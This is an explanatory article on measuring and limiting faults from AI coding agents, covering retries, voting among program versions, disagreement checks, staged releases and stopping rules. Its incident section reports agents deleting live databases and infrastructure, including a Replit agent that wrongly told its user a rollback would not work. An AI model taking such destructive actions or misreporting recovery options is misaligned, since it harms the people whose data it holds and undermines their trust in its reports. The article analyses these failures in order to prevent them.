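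The company can't stop reviewing, because all three wrong boundaries would then escape, exceeding its tolerance of two. But it can focus reviewers on changes that alter a comparison, a date or a limit, which a program can pick out. Suppose there are 150 of these a month and they contain all three wrong boundaries. If reviewers spend 20 minutes on each change and catch two of the three faults, this review costs $5,000 a month instead of $20,000, and one fault escapes instead of two. A specialist still spends an extra hour on each of the 50 changes that affect payments or permissions.

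A reviewer's rejection also has to stop the merge. Jarmak contrasts this with an advisory review, in which a change may go ahead despite a recorded rejection.

Reviewers also keep code short and consistent, so if the other changes go unreviewed, small lapses can build up and make later changes harder. The list of risky changes may also be incomplete. Reviewing 50 of the other changes each month, chosen at random, would take ten hours and cost $1,000. If reviewers found no faults in six months, the owners could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of these changes are faulty when they merge, provided that the reviewers would have noticed any.

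## Try again, compare several versions, or let them vote

The checks in the invented pipeline stop 18 faulty changes a month. A developer's rework costs $50 per change, while another attempt by the agent costs $1, so the owners may want to pay for more attempts. They can use the extra attempts in three ways. The agent can retry after a check rejects its change. It can write several versions from the start, and the harness can warn a person if the versions behave differently. Or the harness can hold a vote and accept the answer that most of the versions give.

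Retrying, comparing versions and voting work only if the attempts fail in different ways. A retry doesn't help if it repeats the mistake, comparison misses a mistake that all the versions share, and in a vote among three versions, a correct one loses if the other two share an error.

### Retry after a failed check

A retry starts only when a check fails, so it can't remove the faults that the checks miss. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for how far these faults limit success:

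```
chance of a correct result within N attempts = (a / s) × (1 - (1 - s)^N)

a = chance that an attempt is correct and passes the checks
s = chance that an attempt passes the checks, correct or not
```

As N grows, the chance approaches a/s. In the invented pipeline, 98% of attempts are correct and 0.2% are faulty but pass anyway. If the checks accept every correct change, a/s is 0.98/0.982, or 99.8%. Retries can therefore replace nearly all of the 18 rejected changes, but about 2 in 1,000 accepted changes will still be faulty.

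The limit is much lower on hard tasks. Suppose an agent solves a task correctly in 1% of attempts and writes a wrong program that passes the tests in 2%. If it retries until something passes, the result will be wrong two times out of three.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on short Python functions. They let models retry until a program passed the original tests, then checked it with a much larger set of tests. Each correct program earned 1 point, and each wrong one that had passed the original tests lost between 0 and 8 points. When wrong programs lost points, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free, and for some weak models it was zero. The models are from 2024 or earlier, but any model that retries mostly on hard tasks will have the same problem.

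In the invented pipeline, a retry saves $49 and an escaped fault costs $3,000, so a retry is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of an escaped fault by less than 1.6 percentage points. Retrying after a missing import easily meets this condition, because the checks catch the error even if it returns. A wrong boundary returns in 90% of reruns, and the checks miss two out of three wrong boundaries. If a reviewer noticed the first one by luck, a retry has a 60% chance of sending the same mistake to users, at an expected cost of $1,800. The harness can prevent this by turning the reviewer's finding into a test before the agent tries again.

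Some pipelines rerun the check instead of the agent, because tests can be flaky. Jarmak warns that a pipeline that reruns a check until it passes will accept some faulty changes by chance, and recommends recording how many attempts each pass took. If a flaky test misses a certain fault in 30% of its runs, a pipeline that accepts any pass within three runs will miss that fault 66% of the time.

A retry can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) examines when it is worth replacing every flagged answer. The change in the number of correct answers is

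```
change = flagged answers × (π × R - (1 - π) × D)

π = share of flagged answers that are really wrong
R = share of those wrong answers that the retry corrects
D = share of correct flagged answers that the retry spoils
```

A model that answered about 28% of 1,319 questions correctly gained only 8 more correct answers from such retries, which could easily be chance. The risk is much smaller for an agent that gets 98% of its changes right, because D is then about 2%. Even if half the alarms were false and retries fixed only a tenth of the real faults, the agent would gain more correct changes than it lost.

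The bigger obstacle is that models almost never solve some tasks. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solves problems from a mathematics benchmark in 27% of attempts on average. Ten attempts would solve 96% of the problems if all were equally hard, but the measured success rates give only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Another small model, Gemma-7B, struggles mostly with the same ones. Whatever its average score, a second model helps only if it does better on the tasks that the first still fails.

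### How voting reduces errors

Suppose three versions of a program each give a wrong answer with probability p, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if exactly two versions are wrong or if all three are:

```
exactly two wrong:  3 × p² × (1 - p)
all three wrong:    p³
majority wrong:     3p² - 3p³ + p³ = 3p² - 2p³
```

With p at 2%, the result is about 0.12%, so voting would reduce the 20 faulty changes a month to about one. But a majority makes whichever answer is more common even more common:

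| Chance that one version is wrong | Chance that the majority of three is wrong |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.12% |
| 20% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 97% |

The formula applies to each task separately, so applying it to the average error rate can be misleading. Model B, which fails every task 5% of the time, would fail only 0.7% of the time with three votes. Model A, which always fails the same 5% of tasks, would still fail all of them.

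Reviewers who vote have the same limitation. Iyengar reports that about a third of the wrong answers on one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight model judges, so a majority vote would accept each of those answers.

A vote among programs has to be based on their outputs, because two correct programs can be written differently. In N-version programming, an idea from the 1970s, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and a system runs them side by side and uses the majority's output. A pipeline can use less computation by comparing versions on test inputs before the merge and keeping one that agrees with the majority. Either method can fail when two or more versions fail on the same input, which is called a common-mode failure.

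### Twenty-seven programs by students

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of N-version programming. Students at two universities, working separately, each wrote part of a simple anti-missile system in Pascal. The program reads radar data, tests 15 conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program.

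Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, about 127 such inputs would be expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons give the same answer in exact mathematics, but not always with rounded numbers. Other students handled only one of the two cases in which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson do not blame the specification, which earlier use had helped to correct.

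Voting still lowered the failure rate. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, report an average of 0.07% for one program and 0.004% for three programs that vote. That is about 17 times better, but the rate would have been roughly 0.0001% if the programs had failed independently. They also found that faults in unrelated parts of two programs could cause failures on the same input. Programs that look different can therefore still fail together, so a team has to compare the inputs on which they fail rather than their code.

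### Forty-eight programs by coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with the same specification. They combined five harnesses with 23 models and had each combination write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

| Result | Number |
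|---|---|
| Programs that never failed | 27 of 48 |
| Inputs on which at least two programs failed | 429 (115 expected if independent) |
| Average failures of one program | 387 |
| Average failures of three programs with a vote | 131 |
| Trios that never failed | 11,844 of 17,296 |

Voting cut the average number of failures by two thirds, even though the failures were not independent. The published totals fit a simple pattern in which 18 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, two others shared 10 failures, and no other failures overlapped. In that pattern, any trio with at least two of the 18 programs fails on all 419 inputs. Such trios make up 31% of all trios, while 37.5% of single programs have the fault, so voting hardly reduced the chance of encountering it. Most of the gain came from outvoting failures that programs did not share.

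Voting worked much better against failures on other inputs. The average program failed 387 times, about 157 times on the 419 shared inputs and 230 times on others. Voting reduced the 157 to 131 and the 230 to almost nothing. One bad program, which failed on the 419 shared inputs and 10,050 others, accounted for about 209 of the 230 in that average.

The most common shared fault was a mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this fault would wrongly report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

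The fault appeared in all three languages and with several harnesses. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but they found an ambiguity in only two conditions, both about angles. In the other cases, the request was clear and the programs used the wrong method. A clearer specification might still have helped, for example one that included three nearly aligned points and the correct answer.

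None of the 11 admitted programs written with OpenAI's Codex failed on any input, so a team that had chosen Codex would have done better with one of its programs than with an average trio.

### Less than half of the expected gain

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, reached a less favorable conclusion about voting. They had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages with three kinds of prompt. Programs that failed three basic tests were left out of the votes. The researchers then measured the share of the expected gain that voting achieved:

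```
effectiveness = (reliability with voting - average reliability of one version)
                / (reliability if independent - average reliability of one version)
```

Reliability, here the chance of passing every test for a problem, rose from 0.88 with one program to 0.90 with three and 0.91 with five. Effectiveness was 0.43 with three programs and still only 0.44 with five. It dropped to 0.27 when all three programs came from the same model.

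Mixing models helped more than mixing languages, and changing the prompt made little difference. The most effective pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, had an effectiveness of 0.59 with three programs. No mixture was more reliable than the best single model, GPT-OSS, which scored 0.98 alone. Votes that combined it with GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.97.

Failures overlapped even more on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input. Programs that failed on different tests also often had the same underlying fault. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most contained the same wrong assumption about the layout of a grid.

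In the invented pipeline, a vote among three versions of each change would cut the share of faulty changes from 2% to 0.12% if the versions failed independently. If voting achieved only 43% of that reduction, about 1.2% of changes would still be faulty, and at 27% the share would be about 1.5%. Writing three versions of every change instead of one would add $2,000 a month.

Whether the vote is worth its cost depends on which faults it removes. If the checks still catch 90% of the remaining 12 faulty changes, 1.2 faults escape instead of 2, and the owners save about $2,760 a month on damage and rework. But if the vote removes only missing imports and invented packages, which the checks would have caught anyway, 2 faults still escape and the owners save $400 a month.

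The two studies' findings sound different mainly because the studies measure different things. Ron and colleagues count the failures of each program, and voting easily removes the thousands of failures that one bad program causes. Nogueira and colleagues count a program as a success only if it passes every test, and they compare the result with what would be possible if programs failed independently.

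The two studies give similar results when the second measure is applied to the first study. There, the share without any failures rose from 56% for single programs to 68% for trios. If the same numbers of failures had been independent, roughly 90% of trios would have had none, so voting achieved a little over a third of the possible gain. Both studies therefore support finding the best single model before adding a vote.

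### A million steps without an error

Voting has worked far better on a task with very small steps. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. If errors compound from step to step, a model that gets 99.9% of moves right has practically no chance of finishing.

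The researchers gave each move to a separate query. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy for choosing the next move, the previous move and the current position of every disk. The model, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, had to return the next move and the resulting position. It never saw the rest of the conversation, so an earlier wrong answer could influence it only if that answer had won its vote.

For each move, the system collected answers until one had three more votes than any other. If a correct answer with probability p competes with a single wrong one, the correct answer wins by a lead of k with probability

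```
chance that the correct answer wins = 1 / (1 + ((1 - p) / p)^k)
```

If p is 99.9% and the winner needs a lead of k = 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves, so the chance of any error in the whole task is about 0.1%. If p is 99%, a lead of three would allow about one error in the task, but a lead of four would reduce the chance of any error to about 1%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

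The system also discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens had an error rate of around 10%, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. An earlier version had tried to repair badly formatted answers, but the format was often wrong because the model had become confused, and errors made in that state were more likely to be correlated.

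The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. One move needed 18 votes because the model repeatedly mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. If the model had made that mistake in more than half of its answers, requiring a larger lead would have made the wrong move more likely to win.

The cost is roughly the price of one answer multiplied by the number of steps and by k. Three votes per move come to more than 3.1 million answers, so the researchers first measured several models on a sample of moves. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20B had the lowest expected cost, but OpenAI's service was more reliable than the one hosting it, so they chose gpt-4.1-mini, which had the lowest expected cost of the proprietary models even with the extra votes. Asking for several moves per query would not have saved money, because whole sequences would have had to match and the expected cost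 grows exponentially with their length.

### What ordinary programming lacks

The puzzle suits voting unusually well. Every move has one correct answer, so a program can compare votes exactly. To choose a move, the model needs only the position of the disks and the strategy, which Meyerson and colleagues supplied. All moves are also about equally difficult. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short ordinary program could solve the puzzle too, but they wanted to test whether models could carry out a long series of steps.

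A request to add a discount to an online shop has none of these advantages. Somebody has to divide the work into steps, and a mistake in that plan affects every later step. Two correct functions may have different names and structures, so votes rarely match exactly. The right choice may depend on a file that the model hasn't read. If the request is vague, the most common interpretation may be wrong.

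In early experiments, Meyerson and colleagues had agents divide problems into steps themselves and vote on the divisions. The system multiplied five-digit numbers without error and six-digit numbers with about 95% accuracy. Multiplication problems have exact answers, so the results are only weak evidence that the method would work for software design.

Some programming work does resemble the puzzle. Suppose a company has to convert 10,000 settings from an old format to a new one and has written down the rule for each type of setting. Each conversion is a small step with one correct result, so voting could work well. But the company should first ask whether a model could write a program to do the conversions, since people could then test that program once.

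### Disagreement as a warning

When two versions give different outputs for the same input, and only one output can be correct, at least one version is wrong. Engineers relied on this long before language models existed. Knight and Leveson describe an Airbus A310 control system that ran two programs and disconnected itself if their results differed too much. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its two programs gave different results.

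*Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on 16 models. Each model wrote ten programs for each of 590 short Python tasks from the MBPP and HumanEval benchmarks. The researchers generated about 1,000 inputs per task by altering existing test inputs and looked for differences between the programs' outputs. They needed a correct program only to evaluate the method afterward.

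Disagreement between programs revealed 69% of the tasks on which a model made errors in MBPP and 66% in HumanEval. It also sets a minimum error rate. When two programs disagree on an input, at least one of them is wrong, so their average error rate must be at least half their disagreement rate. For example, two programs that disagree on 10% of inputs must be wrong on at least 5% of inputs on average.

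Writing more programs reveals more errors, but with diminishing returns. These are the detection rates for GPT-4o:

| Programs per task | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 33% |
| 5 | 64% | 58% |
| 10 | 72% | 70% |
| 50 | 81% | 82% |

A higher temperature also helps because it makes the programs more varied. On MBPP, raising it from 0.2 to 1 increased the detection rate from 54% to 81%.

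The method had no false alarms because every task had exactly one correct output for each input. In ordinary software, two correct programs may return the same customers in a different order, so the comparison has to ignore differences that don't matter. An alarm also doesn't show which version is wrong.

Agreement is much weaker evidence than disagreement. Among the MBPP tasks on which all of a model's programs agreed, the average error rate was 19%, compared with 30% for all tasks. The method can't detect an error that every version repeats. If each version has a 90% chance of containing the same wrong boundary, ten versions will disagree about 65% of the time, but two will disagree only 18% of the time. Even versions that differ will seem to agree unless the inputs include the boundary value.

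When a request is unclear, checking whether the versions disagree is more useful than taking a vote. If 51% of versions written for an "adults only" rule wrongly exclude 18-year-olds, the majority of three will be wrong about half the time, but the three will disagree in 75% of cases. When they disagree, the harness can ask the requester what they meant, and the answer can become a permanent test.

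### Choose between a retry, a vote and a better specification

Whether to try again, compare several versions or take a vote depends on how often the error recurs and whether the checks catch it. The pipeline's owners can estimate how often it recurs by rerunning a failed task ten times for $10, and can test the checks by planting the same error in correct changes.

| Share of reruns with the error | Do the checks catch it reliably? | What to do |
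|---|---|---|
| Well below half | Yes | Retry, at most two or three times |
| Well below half | No | Write several versions and ask a person when they disagree, or vote if nobody can answer in time |
| About half or more | Yes or no | Improve the request, add a test or a tool, or give the task to a person |

Ten reruns give only a rough estimate of the error rate. If the error appears in five of them, the true rate could be from about 24% to 76%, so a vote could make the error more frequent.

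In the hypothetical pipeline, missing imports recur in 20% of reruns and the checks catch them, so a retry is enough. Invented packages recur in half of reruns, so a list of approved packages is a better choice. Wrong boundaries recur in 90% of reruns, and a majority vote among three versions would still be wrong 97% of the time. A request template that asks for exact limits costs almost nothing per change. If it prevented two of the three wrong boundaries each month, escaped faults would fall from 2 to about 0.7.

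## Release in stages and watch for failures

The owners of the invented pipeline now know how often the agent's changes are faulty, which errors recur and which ones the checks miss. They still have to decide whether the agent may merge changes on its own, and what would make them withdraw that permission.

### Write the acceptance rule before the test

Before the test, the owners should write down an acceptance rule that states how many changes the agent will make and how many may be faulty, because a bad result is easy to explain away afterward. By the rule of three, 150 changes without a fault are enough to show, with about 95% confidence, that fewer than 2% of the agent's changes are faulty. But a single fault fails the agent, so good agents often fail this test. A longer test that allows a few faults lets good agents pass much more often without making it easier for bad ones.

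| True share faulty | Chance of 150 changes without a fault | Chance of 386 changes with at most 3 faults |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 5% |
| 1% | 22% | 46% |
| 0.5% | 47% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 86% | 99.9% |

Preparing, running and grading each change costs $71, so the longer test costs about $27,000 and the shorter one about $11,000. The owners can afford the longer one, since the pipeline saves them over $45,000 a month. Under their rule, the agent should also fail if any fault affects payments or permissions, whatever the total.

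Pan and colleagues treat the evidence behind a pass as expired when the model or its tools change, and call for new tests of whatever the change affects.

### Choose which changes merge without a person

Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time. Good results in one class don't count toward another, and some actions always need approval. In the invented pipeline, a specialist still reviews the 50 monthly changes to payments and permissions, and reviewers still check the 150 that alter a comparison, a date or a limit, which leaves about 800 other changes a month.

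Suppose 300 of the 800 monthly changes edit text on web pages and 10 change the structure of a database. The agent needs 150 faultless changes in each class, which takes two weeks for page text and 15 months for databases. People can therefore keep reviewing the rare classes, and ten database changes cost only $200 a month to review. A program should assign the classes from the changed files, since an agent might describe a risky change as harmless.

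### Release to a few users first

A feature flag is a setting that turns new code on for some users and off for others. *AI code quality* (Hall, 2026) recommends using one to release changes to a small group first. Hall also wants every change to come with a description of how the team will notice a failure and undo the change.

Suppose the software has 100,000 users, and the team releases each day's changes to 1,000 of them, then to 10,000, then to everyone. On a normal day, 2 users in 1,000 see an error message. A program counts these messages among users of the new version and restores the old version if there are too many. This is an automatic rollback. With 21 releases a month, a 5% chance of a false alarm would cause about one needless rollback a month, so these thresholds allow only about 0.1% per stage:

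| Users with the new version | Normal number of errors | Roll back at | Chance of catching a fault that hits 1 user in 100 | Chance of catching a fault that hits 1 user in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 8 | 91% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 36 | nearly 100% | 16% |

If the damage is proportional to the number of users, a fault caught at the first stage costs $30 instead of $3,000. But if a fault affects only one user in 1,000, the faulty code will usually still be released to everyone.

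The two faults that escape each month are wrong boundaries. These produce no error message, so the program would have to count refusals as well. If the site normally refuses 1% of applicants and now also refuses the 2% who are 18, refusals triple.

Some faults don't appear in a small release because they need more load than 1,000 users can produce. On November 12, 2026, a Windows defect made the gateway servers for Microsoft's email service unresponsive. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the defect was exposed only when planned maintenance, redirected Teams traffic and peak use in North America coincided. Endicott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* that it had gone unnoticed for months.

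Settings and data also need a staged release, because they can bypass the stages used for code. Willison (2025) quotes Google's report on a cloud outage in June 2025. New code had neither proper error handling nor a feature flag, and it crashed in every region when a policy record with blank fields spread around the world within seconds.

Other faults take time to appear. Claude Code's memory bug affected only idle sessions, and Anthropic's staff were using different builds from those released to the public. InfoQ reports that the company has since promised gradual releases and soak periods, in which a new version runs for a while before more users get it.

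A rollback can't restore deleted data or recall a payment, and it removes the day's good changes along with the bad one.

### Decide in advance when to stop

The owners also need to notice if the whole pipeline gets worse, for example if 4 faults a month escape instead of 2. They can learn little from a single month, because a pipeline that averages 2 will have 4 or more in about one month out of seven, and one that averages 4 will have 2 or fewer in about one month out of four. The table shows how much a longer count helps.

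| Months of counting | Stop at this many escaped faults | False alarm if the average is 2 | Detection if the average is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1.7% | 21% |
| 2 | 9 | 2.1% | 41% |
| 3 | 11 | 4.3% | 65% |
| 4 | 14 | 3.4% | 73% |
| 5 | 16 | 4.9% | 84% |

It takes five months to get at least an 80% chance of detecting the doubling with less than a 5% chance of a false alarm. By then, ten extra faults have cost $30,000.

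Pan and colleagues recommend sequential monitoring, which weighs the evidence as it arrives. A standard sequential test gives this rule:

```
stop the pipeline:      escaped faults >= 4.0 + 2.9 × months
start the count again:  escaped faults <= 2.9 × months - 2.2
```

The rule divides the likelihood of the record under an average of 4 escaped faults a month by its likelihood under an average of 2. Each escaped fault doubles this ratio, and each month that passes divides it by 7.4 (e²). The owners stop the pipeline when the ratio reaches 16, which is the 80% chance of detection divided by the 5% chance of a false alarm. The test usually takes two to three months to give a result. If the average stays at 2, repeated testing will lead the owners to stop the pipeline by mistake about once every three or four years.

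Caught faults can give an earlier warning. If the agent starts making twice as many errors, the checks will catch about 36 a month instead of 18. A rule that stops the pipeline when the checks catch 15 faults in half a month would detect the increase 79% of the time, with a 4% chance of a false alarm. The rule would not detect a decline in the checks. If their miss rate rose from 10% to 20%, 4 faults would escape each month instead of 2, but the number caught would fall from 18 to 16. The owners therefore have to keep planting known faults.

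All these calculations assume that faults occur independently. For faults that share a cause, the owners need a separate trigger for stopping the pipeline, such as two escaped faults with the same label. A single escaped fault in payments or permissions should also stop the pipeline.

After stopping, the owners can begin by sending every change to a reviewer again, for about $15,000 more than targeted review. They don't have to write everything by hand, which would cost an extra $45,000 a month. The agent gets its permission back after somebody has fixed the cause and the agent has passed the acceptance test again.

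### How a repeated error spreads

A thousand half-hour changes are full-time work for about three developers. If one of them misread "adults only", the other two might not, and the first complaint would probably correct the misunderstanding for good. An agent can misread the phrase the same way in every run, and a complaint won't change later runs unless somebody adds it to the instructions or the tests. If both of the faults that escape each month come from this misreading, and nobody complains for six months, the software will contain 12 copies of the fault. Rolling back the latest release would remove at most a few of them, so somebody would have to search the code for the rest.

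Later runs can also copy the fault from existing code. Suppose the agent gets 20% of new age checks wrong after reading a correct example and 60% after reading a faulty one (invented figures). If f is the share of existing age checks that are faulty, then

```
share of new age checks that are faulty = 0.2 × (1 - f) + 0.6 × f
```

Over time, the share of faulty age checks settles at one third. Suppose a clearer instruction then removes the original cause, so the agent makes the error only after reading a faulty example. It will still get 0.6 × 1/3, or 20%, of new age checks wrong until somebody repairs the old faulty ones.

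### Agents that deleted live data

Accounts of production failures rarely include the number of changes that succeeded, so Pan and colleagues use them to classify causes, not to calculate failure rates.

In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted data from software investor Jason Lemkin's production database. Replit had been using one database for previews, testing and production. The agent reported that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data anyway, according to Fortune (2025). The database was for a demonstration app but held real data, and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. Replit's chief executive called the deletion "unacceptable" and did not dispute the cause.

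Replit now gives every app two databases and doesn't let the agent modify the production one. But when a user publishes the app, the production database receives any structural changes the agent made to the other database, including deleted columns and tables. Somebody still has to check those changes before publishing.

*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes another case, in which the engineer Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation could not distinguish the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete. It erased the live network, services and a database with years of course data, which Grigorev later restored with help from AWS. He accepted the blame for letting the agent both plan and carry out the changes, which removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion.

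Code tests and reviews could not have stopped either deletion, because neither was a faulty code change waiting to be merged. An agent that only writes code does not need access to live systems, and it should not have access to backups either. In a database incident that Jarmak analyzes, a single failure could affect both the data and the backups. Jarmak also notes that a warning in the prompt does not reduce an agent's actual access.

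### Amazon's disputed incidents

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, let its coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. According to a Financial Times report summarized by GeekWire, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the service interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon called this a user error and said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. The company told The Stack that an engineer had used a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro requests authorization by default.

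Both accounts can be true, since the agent could have chosen the deletion while the permissions allowed it. The Pragmatic Engineer argues that the engineer who lets a tool run unchecked is at fault. That may be right about who was responsible, but Amazon also began requiring peer review for production access.

A second dispute concerns Amazon's retail website, which had four severe incidents in one week in early 2026. In one, shoppers could not check out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that this mention disappeared before a meeting about the incidents.

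Amazon says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In its account, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the error have a broader impact than it should have. The company calls the cause "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with the tool's bad advice. An outdated wiki can mislead an agent much as a faulty example in the code can.

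Accounts of Amazon's response also conflict. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon planned to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* cites internal documents about temporary measures to add "controlled friction" to changes in about 335 critical retail systems.

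Amazon also said it had seen no compelling evidence of more incidents with AI tools. But it released no data that would let outsiders check this, according to a Register report excerpted in Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*.

### A large outage from ordinary automation

The AWS outage of October 19 and 20, 2025 affected many more services than the Kiro incident. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* attributes the outage to automation that updates DNS, the directory that translates names into network addresses, and mentions no AI-written code.

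Three copies of a program apply new versions of the directory. Each copy checks once, at the start, that its version is newer than the current one. That night one copy ran so slowly that its check was out of date by the time it overwrote a newer version with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old version as obsolete, which left a major database service without an address. The automation could not repair this. Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but the disruption to other services lasted more than 14 hours in total.

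AWS switched off the automation worldwide until it could fix the flaw, and planned to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove after failed health checks. A similar failure can occur in a coding pipeline if it tests a change but merges it after other changes have altered the code. The pipeline should rerun the tests on the current code just before the merge.

Microsoft also said that AI did not cause its 24-hour outage, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*. Large outages happen without coding agents, so an outage at a company that uses them is weak evidence against the agents.

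### Surveys and comparisons

In a survey from July and August 2026, 81% of engineering leaders reported a production incident or outage at their organization linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the 300 respondents worked at large US and UK companies with complex, mission-critical software. The research firm Coleman Parkes ran the survey for Undo, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). Undo sells debugging tools, so it benefits from alarming answers.

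The bigger problem is that companies were asked whether they had one or more incidents in six months, however many changes they made. The invented pipeline would let 12 faults escape in that time while staying within its tolerance. If one in seven of those faults caused an incident, 82% of companies with such a pipeline would answer yes. The figure also can't show whether code written by people would have caused fewer incidents.

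The survey is better evidence about how engineers now spend their time. Respondents estimated that their engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 writing code, and 79% said releases were no faster than before AI. The hours are managers' estimates of other people's time, but they are a good reason to include debugging when calculating a pipeline's savings.

Comparisons of code quality also come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Nolan cites the code-review company CodeRabbit, which examined 470 open-source changes and found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code as in human code. The security firm Apiiro found about ten times as many security issues among developers who used AI as among those who didn't. Neither result shows how one team's defects or rollbacks changed after it adopted AI, because the groups compared may have differed in skill or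 worked on different tasks.

A before-and-after comparison needs both the number of failures and the number of changes, because total failures can rise while the rate per change falls. Suppose a company goes from 1,000 changes and 1 escaped fault a month to 5,000 changes and 3 escaped faults. Its users encounter three times as many faults, although the rate per change has fallen by 40%.

Watching for failures also takes time. In the invented pipeline, developers writing code by hand would let 1 fault escape a month, and the agent lets 2 escape. Even if the owners knew the old rate exactly, they would need about ten months of data to detect that difference as reliably as they could detect a rise from 2 to 4 a month with five months of data. Several teams could get an answer sooner by pooling their records. If they adopted the agent in different months, they could also separate its effect from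 the effects of other changes that year.
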